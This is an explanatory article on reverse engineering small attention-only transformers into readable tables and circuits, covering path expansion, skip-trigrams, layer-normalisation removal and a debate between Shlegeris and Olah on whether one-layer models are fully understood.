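# Reverse engineering small transformers into readable programs, and whether the results hold in large language models

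## What it means to read a transformer as a program

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, including the ones in ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, it computes a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Engineers design its overall layout, but a training procedure sets its weights, or parameters, which are the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Training leaves no record of what any of these numbers is for, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. Its most ambitious form is reverse engineering, turning a trained network into something a person can follow, much as a programmer can recover source code from machine instructions.

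For transformers, this work took its present shape in December 2021, when Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They rewrote some very small language models in a form whose parts they could inspect directly, and hoped to find patterns that would also turn up in large models.

### One sentence through the model

Suppose the text so far is *They waited for Ralph all morning. "R* and the model has to continue it. The text breaks off inside a name because transformers work on tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments (about 50,000 in the 2021 models). Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so "Ralph" in mid-sentence is a single token. After an opening quotation mark there is no space, so the name is split into two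 tokens, "R" and "alph", and the correct next token is "alph".

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers that it looks up in a matrix. In most of the 2021 models this vector had 768 entries; in large models it can have tens of thousands. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Each layer reads from the stream and can change it only by adding its output, so to remove something, a later layer has to add its negative.

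Each block of the model then makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from the attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to compute three short vectors at every position, called the query, key and value. It scores each position up to and including the current one by taking the dot product of the current query and that position's key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream. At "R", a suitable head gives most of its attention to the earlier token "Ralph", and what it adds to the stream favours "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that partly specialise in completing split words like this. A head computes where to attend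 separately from what to move, and the analysis of whole models builds on that separation.

The second addition comes from the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position separately through a layer of nonlinear neurons. One matrix expands the vector, typically to four times its length. A nonlinear function then acts on each entry, for instance by setting negative values to zero, and another matrix shrinks the result back to size. If x is the stream before the block, then

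x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and the next block starts from x″. (Most models also rescale the vector before each layer reads it, a step that analysts can largely absorb into the neighbouring matrices.) GPT-3, the large model of the time, has 96 such layers. The stream at the end is the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers added on the way.

Finally, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector at "R" into logits, the scores for each possible next token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Each logit is a sum of contributions, so the model can predict the right token even when no single contribution ranks it first. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, examined how a one-layer model completed the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, whose last token, "E", has to come after "IN". The contribution straight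 from the input was largest for "Mrs", the attention contribution for "ely" and the MLP contribution for "ATION", but only "E" scored fairly high on all three.

### Measuring a prediction, and a change in it

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and a drop of one nat means the geometric mean of p has risen by a factor of about 2.7. The model that completed ACETYLCHOLINE has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 8.3 nats. Training lowered the loss to about 3.3 nats, which corresponds to a probability of roughly one in 28 for the right token.

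The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, q, departs from another, p. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when the two sets are identical and is also measured in nats. A shift from even odds between two tokens (p) to odds of 90 to 10 (q) gives a divergence of about 0.5. Unlike loss, it doesn't depend on which token is correct, so it shows how much a change to a model moves the predictions but not whether they got better.

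Researchers usually test part of a model by ablation, which means removing or replacing that part to see what changes. If deleting a head raises the loss on some text, the head was helping the model predict that text, and if the loss falls, the head was making the predictions worse.

### From image classifiers to language models

Attempts to extract explicit procedures from neural networks are older than transformers. In the 1990s, researchers were turning recurrent networks into finite-state automata, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). The direct ancestor of the transformer work, though, is a series of articles on vision published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. The series covered InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, and the plan was to study it neuron by neuron.

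In *Zoom In*, which opened the series, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative: networks consist of features, weights connect these features into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form in different models. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activations, which are the values its layers compute on a given input. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour.

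Their clearest case was a family of neurons that respond to curved edges, each at its own angle. A curve neuron receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, laid out along the path of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. Anyone who knows what the connected neurons stand for can work out the procedure from the weights. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this reading in *Curve Circuits* by building an artificial network from scratch on the same principles. Its curve neurons responded to synthetic curves much as the originals did, across a range of sizes and angles. Olah and colleagues had only what they called anecdotal evidence that the same features recur across models, chiefly curve detectors and a few other simple features in several vision networks. Whether findings in small transformers hold in large ones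 is a version of the same question.

InceptionV1 also showed that features can be hard to read from single neurons. One of its middle layers has a neuron that detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This is an example of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with n. The overlap does little damage as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. The usual evidence for it is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but these can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature.

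The comparison with compiled software dates from the same series. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) likens weights to assembly instructions and neurons to registers, the storage slots those instructions operate on. Someone reverse engineering machine code has to invent names for what the registers hold, and someone analyzing a network has to do the same for its neurons.

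In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) argues that we can try to understand a network the way programmers understand software. Nobody can learn what a network does by trying all its inputs, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. Ordinary software has the same problem, and programmers get around it by reading the code, a finite description that covers every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description. But a reader can't understand an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are, so the first step is to split the network's activations into variables, or features. Olah concedes that "feature" is hard to define. Requiring a feature to be a property people can articulate excludes features humans don't understand, while allowing any function of the input makes a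 "car and cat detector" as valid as a car detector.

Compiled software had source code, or at least a programmer with a design, but nobody wrote a source program for a neural network. Training may well arrive at computations that no short program describes. The comparison with compiled software therefore explains what reverse engineers are looking for, but it isn't evidence that they can find it.

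Transformers required a different method because attention heads have no counterpart in the vision networks and the residual stream has no natural units to name. One could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the output. Elhage and colleagues also made little headway with MLP neurons, which they called a major weakness of their work. So they trained attention-only models, transformers without MLP layers, of at most two layers. One can describe nearly everything in these models in terms of input tokens and output logits, whose meanings are known in advance, just as one can describe some functions in a program by their arguments and return value alone. This avoids the problem of finding the variables, but the problem returns when MLP layers are included.

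### Three things that pass for readable

A claim to have made a model "human-readable" can refer to quite different achievements.

The most literal form is a table of weights whose rows and columns have meanings. If the rows are input tokens and the columns are output tokens, each entry is the amount by which an input token raises or lowers an output token's logit. A one-layer attention-only model can be rewritten entirely as such tables, and they hold for every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, a single table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues liken the result to a giant linear regression or a large database, in that the algorithm is fully understood but there is too much of it for anyone to keep in mind. A legible entry also may not matter. In the model that completed ACETYLCHOLINE, the largest entry in the direct table from "IN" to the output belongs to "utions",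 a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner, Wu and Batson found that this entry had a slight, harmful effect, slight because other contributions outweigh it.

A circuit for one behaviour is far smaller. According to Barez and colleagues, some researchers search for the components that reproduce a behaviour over a set of prompts, while others trace how features lead to the output on a single prompt. Both approaches can produce a diagram that fits on a page, but the diagram is not guaranteed to hold for other inputs. Most current methods also explain the choice of only one token, whereas much of what people want explained, such as a chain of reasoning, extends over many.

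The third achievement is a program that works on every input and is still short enough to understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, describes the field as aiming for this when it speaks of completely specifying a network's computation, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode. The artificial curve neurons come close for one small family of units. Elhage and colleagues saw the beginnings of such a program in two-layer language models, where one head can use another head's output. They wrote that the model becomes "much more like a computer program running an algorithm" and less like a set of look-up tables. But the algorithm they found described only some of the heads and left the rest of the model as tables.

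Reverse engineering a model can produce a weight table, a circuit or a program. Only a program would be both short and complete, since weight tables are long and circuits leave out part of what the model does. Programs are also the rarest of the three. Readers therefore learn little from a report that someone has "reverse engineered" a model until they know which of these was produced.

### Four things that might scale

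Asking whether the results "scale" to large models likewise means asking several questions. The following sections cover them separately, because answering yes to one settles little about the others.

The notation describes a transformer as heads and layers that add to a shared stream. This description follows from the architecture, so it applies to large models as well as small ones, but that doesn't make the models simple. The nonlinear MLP layers also limit how far anyone can multiply it out. The notation is still in use. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah restated the 2021 account of attention heads with features in place of tokens.

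Another question is whether a particular mechanism recurs in different models. Algebra can't guarantee this, so it has to be checked by examining the models. The best-known candidate is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues reported in their first paper that large models contain many induction heads.

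The claim that the whole explanation of a task carries over to a large model is stronger. A large model may contain the mechanism that a small model uses for addition, for example, but also run others alongside it, or use that mechanism for something else. Barez and colleagues list as a standing limitation of the field that researchers can identify a pathway that does affect the output and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

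Elhage and colleagues were cautious from the start about the goal of explaining everything a large model does. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with those layers, so one can understand less than a third of the parameters without understanding the MLP layers. By late 2026, complete understanding was one of six research orientations in the survey by Barez and colleagues, alongside a "pragmatic" one that judges interpretability by how useful it is for specific safety tasks.

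## Rewriting the model as a sum of paths

Software computes attention in a form that suits graphics processors but is hard to read. Elhage and colleagues rewrote it in an equivalent form, in which the output is a sum with one term for each route from the input tokens to the logits. They called this rewriting path expansion. It takes only basic linear algebra, and most of it wasn't new. Nine months earlier, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas had derived the same sum in *Attention is not all you need* (2021) to prove that attention layers with no residual stream and no MLP layers quickly make the vectors at all token positions identical as depth grows.

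### One head at a time

In the usual description, an attention layer stacks the results of its heads, r¹, r² and so on, into one long vector and multiplies that by a single output matrix. Cutting the matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head, gives

[W_O¹ W_O² …] · [r¹; r²; …] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + …

Each head has its own output matrix and adds its own vector to the residual stream, unaffected by the other heads in its layer.

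In symbols, a head computes the values v_j = W_V x_j, where x_j is the residual stream at position j. It averages them at the current position i using its attention weights, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and multiplies the average by W_O. Substituting each step into the next gives

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

In words, the head transforms the stream at every visible position by one fixed matrix and adds up the results in proportion to its attention. The weights A_ij work across positions and W_O W_V works inside each vector, so the order of the two operations makes no difference. Elhage and colleagues write this for a whole text at once as

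h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

The factor to the left of the ⊗ sign mixes positions, and the factor to the right transforms each position's vector separately.

The attention weights come from a similar substitution. The score that position i gives to position j is the dot product of the query W_Q x_i and the key W_K x_j, which equals x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. For all positions together,

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

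where x has one column per position, and the softmax leaves out positions later than the current one. Queries and keys have disappeared from the description, and the pattern depends only on the stream and one combined matrix. (The formula omits a constant scaling factor, which can go into W_Q.)

The four matrices of a head therefore affect the model's output only through two products, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V. In most of the 2021 models, each product is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64, because a head's queries, keys and values have 64 entries each. Running a model with the products would be very slow, but they are easier to interpret than the separate matrices. The individual entries of the separate matrices have no meaning, because rotating all of a head's queries and keys together would change those entries without changing any score.

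### Freezing the attention patterns

A head is still not a linear function of its input, because x also appears inside the softmax. To handle this, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice on the same text. They record every head's attention pattern in the first run and hold the patterns at those values in the second. The output is the same, but the second run consists only of additions and multiplications by fixed matrices, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. In the sentence about Ralph from the previous section, the logit of "alph" becomes the sum of an amount due to "They", an amount due to "waited", and so on through the text.

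This linear function is valid only for one text, because another text produces different attention patterns. It can't show what would happen if the sentence were about Simon, since the heads might then attend to different tokens. Freezing the patterns separates the linear effect of attending to a token from the nonlinear computation of where to attend.

### Multiplying out the layers

The simplest case is a transformer with no layers at all. It embeds the current token with the matrix W_E and goes straight to the logits with the unembedding matrix W_U:

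T = W_U W_E

Nothing in this model moves information between positions, so it can only predict the next token from the current one. At best, it approximates the bigram log-likelihoods, the logarithms of how often each token follows any given token. An exact match is generally impossible, because the table of these values has 50,000 rows and columns, and the model has to compute it through a vector of 768 numbers.

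With one attention layer, the stream that reaches the unembedding is the embedding plus what the heads added:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h Aʰ ⊗ W_OVʰ) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

Here Id is the identity, which leaves things as they are, and each bracket is one stage of the model. Multiplying out the brackets gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h Aʰ ⊗ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E)

Expanding the product, which had one factor per stage, gives a sum with one term per path. The term W_U W_E is the direct path from token to logits, and every other term is a path through one head. The direct path also appears in the model without layers, but here it doesn't have to cover all the bigram statistics, because the heads supply some of them. Elhage and colleagues found that it often handles pairs that no general grammatical rule predicts, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

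For a single logit the formula is more concrete. Let i be the position of the final "R" and t_j the token at position j. Then

logit(alph) = (W_U W_E)[alph, R] + Σ_h Σ_j A_ijʰ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E)[alph, t_j]

Apart from the attention weights, everything on the right is an entry in a table whose rows and columns are tokens. The table W_U W_OVʰ W_E is the head's OV circuit, which gives the effect that attending to a given token has on each possible next token. The scores behind the attention weights come from a second table, W_Eᵀ W_QKʰ W_E, the head's QK circuit. In a head that completes split names, the QK entry for "R" and "Ralph" and the OV entry from "Ralph" to "alph" are both high. A pair of entries like this makes up a skip-trigram, and the next section describes skip-trigrams found in trained models.

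However, a high QK entry doesn't guarantee much attention. The softmax compares it with the scores of all the other tokens in the text, so the same entry can produce nearly all of a head's attention in one sentence and very little in another.

### Virtual weights

The matrix W_U W_OVʰ W_E connects input tokens to output logits, although no such matrix exists in the model. It is made of virtual weights. Because layers only ever add to the stream, anyone can compute such a connection between two distant parts of a model by multiplying the matrix with which the earlier part writes to the stream by the matrix with which the later part reads from it:

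W_virtual = W_in (later part) · W_out (earlier part)

Each entry measures how strongly the later part responds to what the earlier part wrote. Rotating the stream leaves this product unchanged, so virtual weights avoid the problem that the stream has no natural units.

Elhage and colleagues also preferred virtual weights to the stream itself because the stream mixes information from many components. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding MLP layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the following layers contain as many again. Virtual weights separate this information by which component writes it and which reads it. However, some virtual weights are irrelevant or harmful to the model, and these interference weights become a serious obstacle once MLP layers are present.

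### Counting the paths

A second attention layer adds another bracket to the product. Multiplying out now also produces terms that run through a head h in the first layer and a head g in the second:

(Aᵍ Aʰ) ⊗ (W_U W_OVᵍ W_OVʰ W_E)

Head h moves information to some position, and head g moves it on from there. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention pattern, Aᵍ Aʰ, and its own OV matrix. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token together fetch information from two tokens back. When one head uses another's output, this is called composition, and virtual attention heads are one type of it.

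At each layer, a path either goes through one of the H heads or bypasses the layer, so a model with L layers has (1 + H)^L paths to the logits. Dong and colleagues also count the paths by length. The number of paths through exactly l heads is H^l multiplied by the number of ways to choose l layers out of L. One layer of 12 heads gives 13 paths. Two such layers give 169, of which 1 bypasses both layers, 24 go through one head and 144 go through two.

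If we ignore the MLP layers, a model of GPT-3's shape, with 96 layers of 96 heads each, has 97^96 paths, or about 5 × 10^190. Nearly all of them are long, and the average path passes through about 95 heads. Even if we keep only the paths through at most two heads, 42 million remain, each with its own table of 2.5 billion entries.

These figures also leave out the attention patterns. A head in the second layer computes its scores from a stream that already includes the first layer's output. In a 12-head model, the query and the key therefore each come through 13 paths, and the head's QK circuit expands into 169 terms. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) give the general formula for any depth in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. The initial length of the programs they obtain from it is exponential in the number of layers.

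The rewriting is exact at any depth, but the result is readable only for very shallow models. The number of terms, 5 × 10^190, somewhat overstates the difficulty, because all of them are built from the same 9,216 heads and long paths may contribute little. Dong and colleagues concluded from their proof that attention networks with a residual stream behave like collections of shallow networks.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths of each length contribute without writing out every path. They froze the attention patterns and ran the model, recording the heads' outputs but adding none of them to the residual stream, which left only the direct path. In the next run they added the recorded outputs, which brought in the paths through one head, and recorded the new outputs. Each further run included paths one head longer, and the drop in loss from each run measured the effect of the added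 paths. In their two-layer model, the 144 two-head paths made only a small difference to the loss. They warned that such paths may matter more in larger models.

### Biases and positions

The formulas above omit several things that real transformers have. Some of them cost almost nothing to put back.

Biases are constant vectors that a layer adds at every position. A head's attention weights sum to one, so averaging a constant returns the same constant. Dong and colleagues show that the value and output biases of an attention-only model therefore add up to one fixed vector, however many layers there are. Query and key biases add three terms to each attention score. Two are the same for every position the head could attend to, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax. The third makes some tokens attract attention whatever the current token is, and is equivalent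 to one extra row in the QK table.

Position matters more, because the formulas so far treat "Ralph" the same wherever it stands. The 2021 models add a position vector p to the stream just before computing queries and keys, so the score becomes

(x_i + p_i)ᵀ W_QK (x_j + p_j)

This multiplies out to four terms, one for each pairing of token or position on the query side with token or position on the key side. The values contain no position vector, so the OV circuit is unchanged. GPT-2 instead adds the position vector to the embedding, which makes it available to every later layer. For models of this type, Huang and colleagues let paths start from a position as well as from a token, which doubles the number of paths through the attention layers.

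Many recent language models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, give the resulting score as

q_iᵀ R^(j−i) k_j

where R is the rotation for one step. Only the distance between the two tokens counts, and in place of a single QK matrix there is one for each distance, W_Qᵀ R^(j−i) W_K. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write the QK circuit in this way. The OV circuit remains a single fixed matrix, as *RoVE* (2026), a proposal to rotate the values as well, points out.

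Rotary encoding complicates reading more when the rotation is faster. It splits queries and keys into pairs of entries and turns each pair at its own rate, by default from one radian per token down to about one radian per 10,000 tokens. Barbero and colleagues found that the queries and keys in Google's Gemma 7B are on average much larger in the slow pairs. For heads that rely on slow pairs, a single table of token scores should be a fair approximation over short distances and a worse one over long distances. The table fails for heads that attend to a token a fixed distance back, such as the previous token, because these heads use the fastest pairs.

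### Layer normalisation

The rescaling that precedes each layer is harder to put back. In GPT-2 it is layer normalisation, which computes

LN(x) = γ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and γ and β are learned. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and analysts can fold it, along with γ and β, into the neighbouring matrices. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) shows that removing the centring step in this way leaves an exactly equivalent model. The division by σ is the part that won't fold, because σ depends on the input.

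Elhage and colleagues treat 1/σ as a variable weight on the paths. It is a single number at each position, so it scales everything a layer reads there by the same factor. But paths through different layers are scaled by different factors, which makes their sizes hard to compare. Because σ depends on the whole stream, deleting one head also changes the weight of all the other contributions.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this second effect in GPT-2 Small. They computed each head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct token in two ways, once with σ held at its recorded value and once by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing σ. On average, the two estimates differed by 49% of the size of the contribution. So even when a sum of paths gives a logit exactly, it can poorly predict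 how the logit changes when one path is removed.

They solved this by removing layer normalisation from trained models. They replaced σ with a fixed average, which turns the operation into a linear map, and fine-tuned the model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, to help it adapt. Replacing every σ at once ruined the models, so they removed one normalisation at a time and added a penalty that kept σ similar across positions. They started with the normalisations before the MLP layers and ended with the one before the unembedding. The process took 300 to 800 training steps per model.

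Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) later did the same in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* by fading out all the normalisations together. The table gives the loss in nats on held-out OpenWebText text, with models fine-tuned in the ordinary way for comparison.

| Model | Normalisation kept | Removed one at a time (2025) | Faded out together (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
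| GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

In the models of Baroni and colleagues, removing normalisation raised the loss by 0.014 to 0.067 nats, so the typical probability of the right token fell by 1.4% to 6.5%. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a smaller increase, 0.009 nats, from folding away all 25 normalisations in a GPT-2-sized model with a modified softmax.

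Results were worse on unfamiliar text. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the XL model of Baroni and colleagues had an average loss of 130 nats, against 2.4 for the original. Three sequences caused this. They contained characters or combinations of characters missing from the fine-tuning data, and the model's predictions on some of these tokens were so confidently wrong that the loss ran into the millions. The failure isn't inevitable, since Kanavalau and colleagues got a loss of 2.65 on the same collection.

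They also explain why the last normalisation is the hardest to remove. While it is in place, lengthening the final vector has no effect on the logits. Without it, training can lower the loss on every token the model already gets right by making the logits larger, so they keep growing. To prevent this, Kanavalau and colleagues had to add a penalty that holds the vector's length near a fixed target.

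In a model without normalisation, the two ways of computing a head's contribution agree exactly. But removing normalisation also changes the model somewhat, so an explanation of the modified model may miss things that the original does. In the original GPT-2 Medium, a few neurons in the last MLP layer regulate how confident the predictions are, and they do so through σ. Ablating the three strongest raised the loss in the original but had no effect in the modified model, which was markedly overconfident. The original also gives the first token of a text a vector far longer than any other, and the modified model does not. Removing normalisation does not make the rest of the model linear either. Attribution patching, a fast linear estimate of the effect of swapping an activation for its value on another prompt, became no more accurate.

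Neither group used models larger than 1.5 billion parameters. Baroni and colleagues report that fine-tuning was unstable and needed extensive retuning for the larger models, so it remains unclear whether the method would work on current language models.

### MLP layers

The nonlinear function in an MLP layer can't be folded away, but path expansion still works on either side of it. In a one-layer model, the input to the neurons before the nonlinearity is

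W_I W_E + Σ_h Aʰ ⊗ (W_I W_OVʰ W_E)

where W_I is the matrix with which the MLP layer reads the stream. This is the formula for the logits again, with neurons in place of output tokens, and it shows how much each token excites or inhibits each neuron, directly or through a head. On the far side, multiplying the layer's output matrix by W_U gives the direct effect of every neuron on every logit. What nobody can do is multiply straight through from tokens to logits.

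Elhage and colleagues left out MLP layers, which, unlike the other simplifications, changes the model itself. Folding in a bias or freezing an attention pattern gives another description of the same model, but an attention-only transformer may have learned different things from a standard one. In a standard transformer, the paths end at every MLP layer and new ones start after it.

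## Reading attention-only models of one and two layers

Path expansion turns a one-layer attention-only model into one table for the direct path from token to logits, plus a QK table and an OV table for each head. A model with 12 heads and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens becomes 25 tables with about 62 billion entries in total, although the model has only about 79 million parameters. Nobody can read them all, so researchers find the largest entries and look for patterns among them.

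### Skip-trigrams

A skip-trigram is a pattern "A ... B C" in which an earlier token A changes how likely C is to follow B, with any number of tokens between A and B. It combines a head's QK entry for B and A with its OV entry from A to C.

Some of the skip-trigrams that Elhage and colleagues found reflect facts about the world. If "Israel" has appeared and the current token is "K", one of them makes "nes" more likely, as the next piece of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Others reflect file formats. Once "lambda" has appeared, a dollar sign and a backslash make "lambda" likely again, because they precede the Greek letter's name in the typesetting language LaTeX. When a skip-trigram made no sense to the researchers, they found it useful to type it into a search engine and look at the suggested completions.

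Most heads use much of their capacity for copying. Their OV tables make each token raise its own logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. Their QK tables direct attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. Such a head repeats words from earlier in the text where they would fit. This is a primitive kind of in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt its predictions to its input. A few other heads depend mainly on position, including one that attends to the current or the previous token.

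Single entries can mislead. A head may have an entry of zero for a useful pattern because another head already covers it. QK entries for different current tokens aren't comparable, since the softmax only compares scores for the same current token. The largest entry can also be one that never helps, as happened with the token "IN". *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* sorted the direct entries for "IN" by their estimated effect on the predictions instead of by size, and "utions" fell far down the list. "E", the correct ending of ACETYLCHOLINE, rose to second place behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

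### "Keep in bay"

Splitting each skip-trigram between two tables also causes a characteristic error. Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Its QK table must make both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV table must make "keep" raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". If the head gives "keep" half of its attention in either case and both OV entries are 4, it adds 2 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" after either "keep ... in" or "keep ... at". It therefore also raises the incorrect phrases "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind".

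The head can't do better, because its effect has the form

f(A, B, C) = f₁(A, B) · f₂(A, C)

where f₁ comes from the QK table and f₂ from the OV table. No factor contains both B and C, so the current token can change how much the head adds but not which next tokens it favours. Elhage and colleagues saw such errors frequently. They think the arrangement is probably a good trade for the model on balance, but they didn't measure how much it costs in loss.

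The direct path can offset the error by favouring "mind" over "bay" after "in", whether or not "keep" has appeared. Two heads can also avoid it by splitting the phrases, one handling "in" and the other "at". This needs a head for each phrase, and *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* points out that it stops working when more skip-trigrams share a source token than there are heads. The heads may then have to represent the skip-trigrams jointly, in which case no single head's tables show what the model has learned.

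### Counting the copying heads

Since copying is so common, Elhage and colleagues wanted to detect it without inspecting the tables by eye. Their measure uses eigenvalues. An OV table M turns a vector with one entry per token into another vector with one entry per token. An eigenvector v is a vector that M only stretches, shrinks or flips:

M v = λ v

If the eigenvalue λ is positive, the tokens in v raise their own logits as a group. The group might be all plural words, or all the ways of capitalising one word. Usually v has both positive and negative entries, so it describes two groups, such as singular and plural words. Each group raises the logits of its own members and lowers those of the other group.

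A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many are complex numbers. A copying head should have mostly positive ones. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, writes the summary as

Σ λ / Σ |λ|

which is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive, 0 if they balance and −1 if all are negative. It is also cheap to compute. A table of 50,000 rows and columns has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues when the head's values have 64 entries, and these equal the eigenvalues of a 64 × 64 matrix that multiplies the same factors in a different order. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree.

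The measure can be misleading, however. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and this OV table:

| | Attending to token 1 | Attending to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the logit of token 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Effect on the logit of token 2 | −2 | 4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is a perfect 1. Yet attending to token 1 lowers token 1's logit. This is possible because eigenvectors don't have to be perpendicular. Here they are (3, 2) and (1, 1), which point in nearly the same direction, so neither corresponds to a single token. The eigenvalues of any table add up to the sum of its diagonal, so a positive score guarantees only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

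Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonal and at how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These measures agreed with the eigenvalues and with their reading of the tables, so the count of 10 probably isn't an artefact. It is less clear what counts as copying, because in slightly larger models they saw heads that carry over gender, number or tense from nearby words. These heads help the model choose pronouns and verb forms without repeating any token.

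### Are one-layer models fully understood?

Elhage and colleagues thought a one-layer model could be understood in the way a large database can, with "no longer any algorithmic mystery". They described the model as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams whose tables can be read directly from the weights. In 2023 Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that this description is false if meant as a mathematical claim.

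His objection concerns the softmax. A head's attention weights sum to one, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others. Earlier tokens can therefore affect each other's influence, which can't happen in a model that adds up skip-trigrams.

To show that the difference matters, Shlegeris used a language of four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model has to predict the last letter from the first three. Seeing only one of the letters A, B, C and D leaves T and F equally likely, and adding up a separate contribution from each letter can't predict all four strings correctly. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which the four letters favour T over F. The strings ending in T require a + c > 0 and b + d > 0, so the sum of all four must be positive. The strings ending in F require a + d < 0 and b + c < 0, so the same sum must be negative. A constant contribution from Q wouldn't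 remove the contradiction.

One attention layer with two heads can nevertheless solve the problem:

| Token | Head 1: score from Q | Head 1: effect | Head 2: score from Q | Head 2: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | very low | none | very high | none |
| B | very high | none | very low | none |
| C | 0 | favours T | 0 | favours F |
| D | 0 | favours F | 0 | favours T |
| Q | very low | none | very low | none |

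If the string begins with B, head 1 puts all its attention on B and adds nothing. If it begins with A, head 1 attends to C or D and adds the right answer. Head 2 attends to C or D and adds the right answer when the string begins with B, and adds nothing when it begins with A.

Shlegeris thinks something similar could happen in a real language model. A head that suggests related nouns in news articles might attend strongly to Python keywords and add nothing to the output when it does, which would turn it off in Python files. Someone who read only its skip-trigrams would expect it to keep suggesting nouns in code. He concluded that the role of an entry depends on the other entries and on which tokens occur together in the data, so it can't be understood from the weights alone.

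Chris Olah, who led the 2021 project, welcomed the example. He replied that he knew skip-trigrams compete for attention but hadn't known the competition could produce this behaviour. He still regards skip-trigrams as the right units and compares them to proteins. A table of how strongly proteins tend to bind to one another is correct even though a strongly binding protein can block a weaker one, but anyone using the table has to keep this blocking in mind.

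The two differ more on the role of data. In Olah's comparison, a list of which proteins block which others in practice would be simpler than the table, but it might fail in an unusual mixture, where the table would still work. He cares most about whether models are safe on inputs unlike their training data, so he worries about explanations tied to a narrow set of inputs. He gave the example of an early attempt to work out how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He found clear patterns, but they did not hold in ordinary text, where the same components were often mainly doing other things.

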